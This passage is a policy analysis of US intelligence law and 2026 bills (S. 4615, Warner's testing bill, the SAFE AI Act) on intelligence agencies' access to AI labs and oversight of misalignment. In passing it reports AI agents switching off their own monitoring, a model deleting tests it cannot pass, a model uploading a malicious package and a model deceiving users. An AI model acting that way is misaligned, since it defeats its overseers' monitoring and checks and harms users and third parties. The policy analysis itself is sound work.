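### Why a company or user could rarely sue

Executive Order 12333, the FBI's guidelines and the 2026 order on testing create no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If the CIA used an undisclosed employee to influence a lab's decisions, it would violate Executive Order 12333, but the lab could not sue for that reason alone. It would have to show that the agency had also broken a statute, a contract or the Constitution.

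Someone with a legal claim must still show standing, which requires a real injury that the defendant caused. The Supreme Court made standing very hard to show in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a challenge to Section 702. The plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who regularly spoke to the kinds of foreigners the government was likely to target. Some had started traveling abroad to talk in person. The Court held, 5 to 4, that the plaintiffs were only guessing that the government would intercept their messages. A threatened injury had to be "certainly impending", and people could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance that might never happen.

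A chatbot user who suspected that a lab was sharing conversations with the NSA would have the same problem, since only the lab and the agency would know. The foundation that runs Wikipedia got further than most plaintiffs by using published facts about how the NSA searches internet traffic to argue that the agency must be copying some of the foundation's messages. But in 2021 a federal appeals court ended the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets.

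FISA is the main exception to the lack of private claims, letting people sue over unlawful electronic surveillance unless they are foreign powers or their agents. Another statute allows claims against the government for willful misuse of stored messages or of certain information collected under FISA. But to sue, people still have to find out about the surveillance. The Al-Haramain charity in Oregon found out only because the government accidentally sent it a classified document. Two of its lawyers won damages, but in 2012 an appeals court reversed the award, holding that FISA's provision for lawsuits does not allow claims against the government itself.

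People facing prosecution have a better chance, because the government must tell them if it plans to use evidence from FISA surveillance against them. Such notice allowed the defendant in the Brooklyn case to challenge the FBI's searches for his messages.

None of this helps much when a lab works with an agency voluntarily. If a lab invites the NSA to read the lab's own test logs, there is no electronic surveillance to sue over. If the lab also hands over customers' conversations, the customers would probably do better to sue the lab under the Stored Communications Act. A lab might have a contract claim if an agency broke their written agreement, but courts refuse to hear lawsuits based on secret agreements to spy.

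### How a president can change the rules

A president can amend Executive Order 12333 without asking Congress or waiting for public comment. The president could drop the ban on secretly influencing American organizations, or the limit on collecting foreign intelligence about Americans' domestic activities. The president could also direct the NSA to check willing labs' models for misalignment. Any such order would normally be public.

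In December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, told the Senate that the public might not always find out when a president departs from an executive order. He had read secret opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel and persuaded the government to declassify his notes on them. By his account, the department held that a president who does this has not violated the order but "modified or waived" it, and need not issue a new one.

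Senator Sheldon Whitehouse was worried about Americans abroad, whose main protection against wiretapping at the time was the probable cause rule in section 2.5 of Executive Order 12333. In 2008 Congress also required a court order, so that a president could no longer waive the protection alone. But that requirement was in Title VII of FISA, which expired in June 2026, so an American engineer at an AI lab's London office may again depend mainly on the executive order.

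The Justice Department's view is partly reasonable, because an order cannot bind a president who is free to revoke it at any time. But a secret waiver leaves the published text in place, so a lab could be relying on a rule that no longer applies. The intelligence committees can demand the legal basis for any intelligence activity, which should reveal a waiver to them, but they could not tell the lab about it if it was classified.

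A president cannot waive a statute in this way. A lab can also withhold an unreleased model from the NSA until Congress changes the law, unless an existing statute lets the government demand the model.

### Limits on domestic work in S. 4615

Most years, Congress passes an intelligence authorization act, which approves the agencies' budgets and often changes their powers. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its version, S. 4615, by 14 votes to 3 in May. The House committee approved H.R. 9624, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated July 9, on July 20. Neither bill appears to have become law. Last year's intelligence act passed as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025), so this year's defense bill is the obvious way to pass a compromise version.

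Several sections of the Senate bill would keep intelligence agencies further from domestic work. Section 308 would bar the Director of National Intelligence from having police, subpoena or law enforcement powers, as the CIA's director already is. If the White House revived the plan for a center to evaluate AI models inside the national intelligence director's office, the center could still test models by agreement, but it could not subpoena a lab's training records.

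The ban would not necessarily conflict with the House's plan to give Fox law enforcement powers. Fox's office is part of the director's organization, but section 308 restricts only the director.

Section 305 covers the National Counterterrorism Center, which is also under the director. The center could receive and keep intelligence on domestic terrorism only to support its work on international terrorism.

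Section 506 is stricter. It would bar the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information "targeting any United States person" and from all secret collection, so the office could not target an American lab. The ban has no exception for consent, although the office would still have to exchange information with private companies. A lab could presumably warn the office about a foreign hacker, but the bill leaves unclear how much the office could then ask about the lab.

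Section 609 matters most for misalignment, although it does not mention AI. The National Security Act now defines "national intelligence" to include threats to the United States and "any other matter bearing on United States national or homeland security". A dangerous model at an American lab arguably fits this definition, even if no foreign power is involved. The definition does not authorize anyone to collect information, but officials who want an intelligence role in misalignment could cite it. Section 609 would replace the whole list with "foreign threats to the United States, its people, property, or interests". It would also define intelligence as foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, whereas the current definition only says that intelligence includes them.

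If section 609 became law, an intelligence agency could not easily apply the term "national intelligence" to a purely domestic case, such as the OpenAI agents that switched off their monitoring. The FBI could still investigate crimes, and the NSA could still protect classified networks.

Section 507 would change less. It would write into statute the NSA director's existing role under executive orders, which is to direct and coordinate signals intelligence across the government, without letting the agency intercept anything new.

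### Intelligence staff in companies and at Commerce

Other parts of S. 4615 would bring intelligence staff closer to the labs. Section 605 would create a fellowship named after former Republican senator Ben Sasse. Each year the CIA, NSA and three other defense intelligence agencies, but not the FBI, would each choose two employees to spend up to a year at organizations with experience in advanced technology. An AI lab would be an obvious host.

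The host, the agency and the employee would all sign an agreement, so the order's rules on undisclosed participation would not be an obstacle. But the bill's required terms mostly protect the government, and none protects the host's secrets. The fellow must return to intelligence work for twice the length of the fellowship, and must not use inside knowledge of the agency's purchasing to help the host. Someone who spends a year among a lab's engineers will learn far more than a visiting tester, so a lab that took an NSA fellow should add its own terms on what the fellow may report back.

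Section 606 would put an Intelligence Community Counterintelligence Office in the Commerce Department's headquarters, near the department's leaders. The Director of National Intelligence would seek an agreement with the Secretary of Commerce to open it by January 2028. The director would appoint its head and have authority over most of its staff. The office would mainly warn Commerce about foreign spies.

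The office would also set up ways for Commerce's experts, including those without security clearances, to share "information and expertise" with intelligence agencies. CAISI's staff could be among these experts. If a lab gave CAISI transcripts of a model deceiving its users, expecting only civilians to read them, Section 606 would create a regular channel through which the intelligence agencies could receive them, though it would not override a confidentiality agreement. A lab that wanted to limit such sharing would need to address it in its agreement with CAISI.

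The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also directs the FBI's counterintelligence division and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to brief AI companies and researchers on threats, and to ask them for information in return. Companies could refuse. The report lists five subjects, all of which concern foreign activity, such as stealing a model's abilities or tampering with its training data.

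Sections 810 and 811 would also make spying on labs easier to prosecute. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, they would treat any enterprise domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as a foreign instrumentality under the economic espionage law. In a case like Linwei Ding's, prosecutors might then need to show only that the engineer meant to benefit his own company in China. That would remove most of the problem that led the judge to overturn Ding's espionage convictions, but it would also erase much of the difference between stealing secrets for a government and stealing them for a business.

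### New duties for the AI Security Center

The intelligence act for 2025 already gives the NSA's AI Security Center a basis in statute. Section 701 of S. 4615 would have the center run a three-year pilot program to share intelligence with AI developers about foreign attempts to exploit their systems. Companies could use the intelligence only to deal with such threats. The program could not set standards for how companies develop or release models, and the section would give no new authority to collect information on US persons.

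Only developers that serve an intelligence agency or the Defense Department could take part, so a lab that refused all such business would get no warnings through the program. The NSA could not exclude a company for its political views. The bill also requires a participant to be a "United States citizen", which is probably a drafting mistake, since the term does not normally describe a corporation.

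Section 704 would require the center to open a test-bed, a secure computing environment where academic and private researchers could study AI security at a subsidized price. They could test unreleased models if the developers agreed. The NSA could restrict what the researchers published only as needed to protect classified or proprietary information. The NSA would have to rely on resources provided under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

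The test-bed is the part of the bill most likely to cover misalignment research. A university team could use it to study why a model deletes tests it cannot pass, if the developer agreed and the NSA accepted this as security research. The NSA's own guidance to developers would be narrower, covering threats to the models and foreign misuse of them.

Two sections deal with intelligence agencies' own AI systems. Section 703 would require the Director of National Intelligence to consider rules for detecting "unexpected behavior" by AI agents that might endanger the agencies' information. That could include an agent switching off its own monitor. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Section 708 would fund research into what happens when an adversary's AI systems interact with the agencies' own. Neither section would give an agency a role in overseeing a lab's commercial models.

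The House bill also includes measures to "codify and expand" the center's role, appoint a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and require more sharing of information about AI threats and safety, according to a summary by the House Intelligence Committee (2026).

### Bills that would compel testing

All the work S. 4615 would have the NSA do with labs requires the labs' agreement. In July, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, proposed a compulsory system in the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). At least 21 days before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to give the AI Security Center access to it, including the weights and the software needed to run it. A developer that did not would have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access before facing a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the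 model was available.

A new board at NIST, with members from the NSA, other agencies and outside the government, would develop the tests for deciding which abilities are dangerous enough to count. The bill's definition of a frontier model is much broader than the one in Trump's June order. It covers serious risks to national security, the economy, or public health and safety, so it could include a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The testing section also has no exception for open-weight models, which the current voluntary program leaves out.

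Warner's bill would therefore remove the most important protection labs now have against the NSA, their right to refuse. The NSA could not block a release, because a developer that had given it access could go ahead after 21 days. But the testing section doesn't restrict what else the NSA may do with the weights. An agency that uses AI models to look for weaknesses in foreign networks would have an obvious reason to keep a copy, and Congress should settle what other uses are allowed before making access compulsory.

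The bill handles misalignment separately, through NIST, a civilian agency that would collect reports of safety incidents and publish a database of them. Warner's definition covers any event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment. It does not require an attacker or a foreign power, so the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded could qualify. But companies would not have to report such incidents, and NIST would have no duty to investigate the model's behavior beyond identifying causes for the database.

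*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The draft would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models. Evaluators who worked at a lab every day could see misalignment that never reached the outside world, as when OpenAI's agents turned off their monitoring.

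The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face might then have a claim against OpenAI without having to prove that anyone at the company meant to break in. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months.

| Proposal | Who would gain power | Does the lab have a choice? | Treatment of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4615 | The NSA's AI Security Center, and counterintelligence staff at Commerce | Yes | Possible research in the test-bed, and rules for agencies' own AI agents |
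| Warner's bill | The NSA's center for testing; NIST for defining risks and recording incidents | No, for frontier models | Voluntary incident reports to NIST |
| SAFE AI Act draft | A regulator in the Commerce Department | No | Evaluators inside companies, and liability for unintended harm |

The draft's regulator could borrow NSA specialists, as CAISI can. Commerce would have to recruit the other evaluators in competition with the labs it would be inspecting.

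The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Warner's bill and the SAFE AI Act would almost certainly have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. Parts of S. 4615 could still become law in December if negotiators add them to the defense bill.
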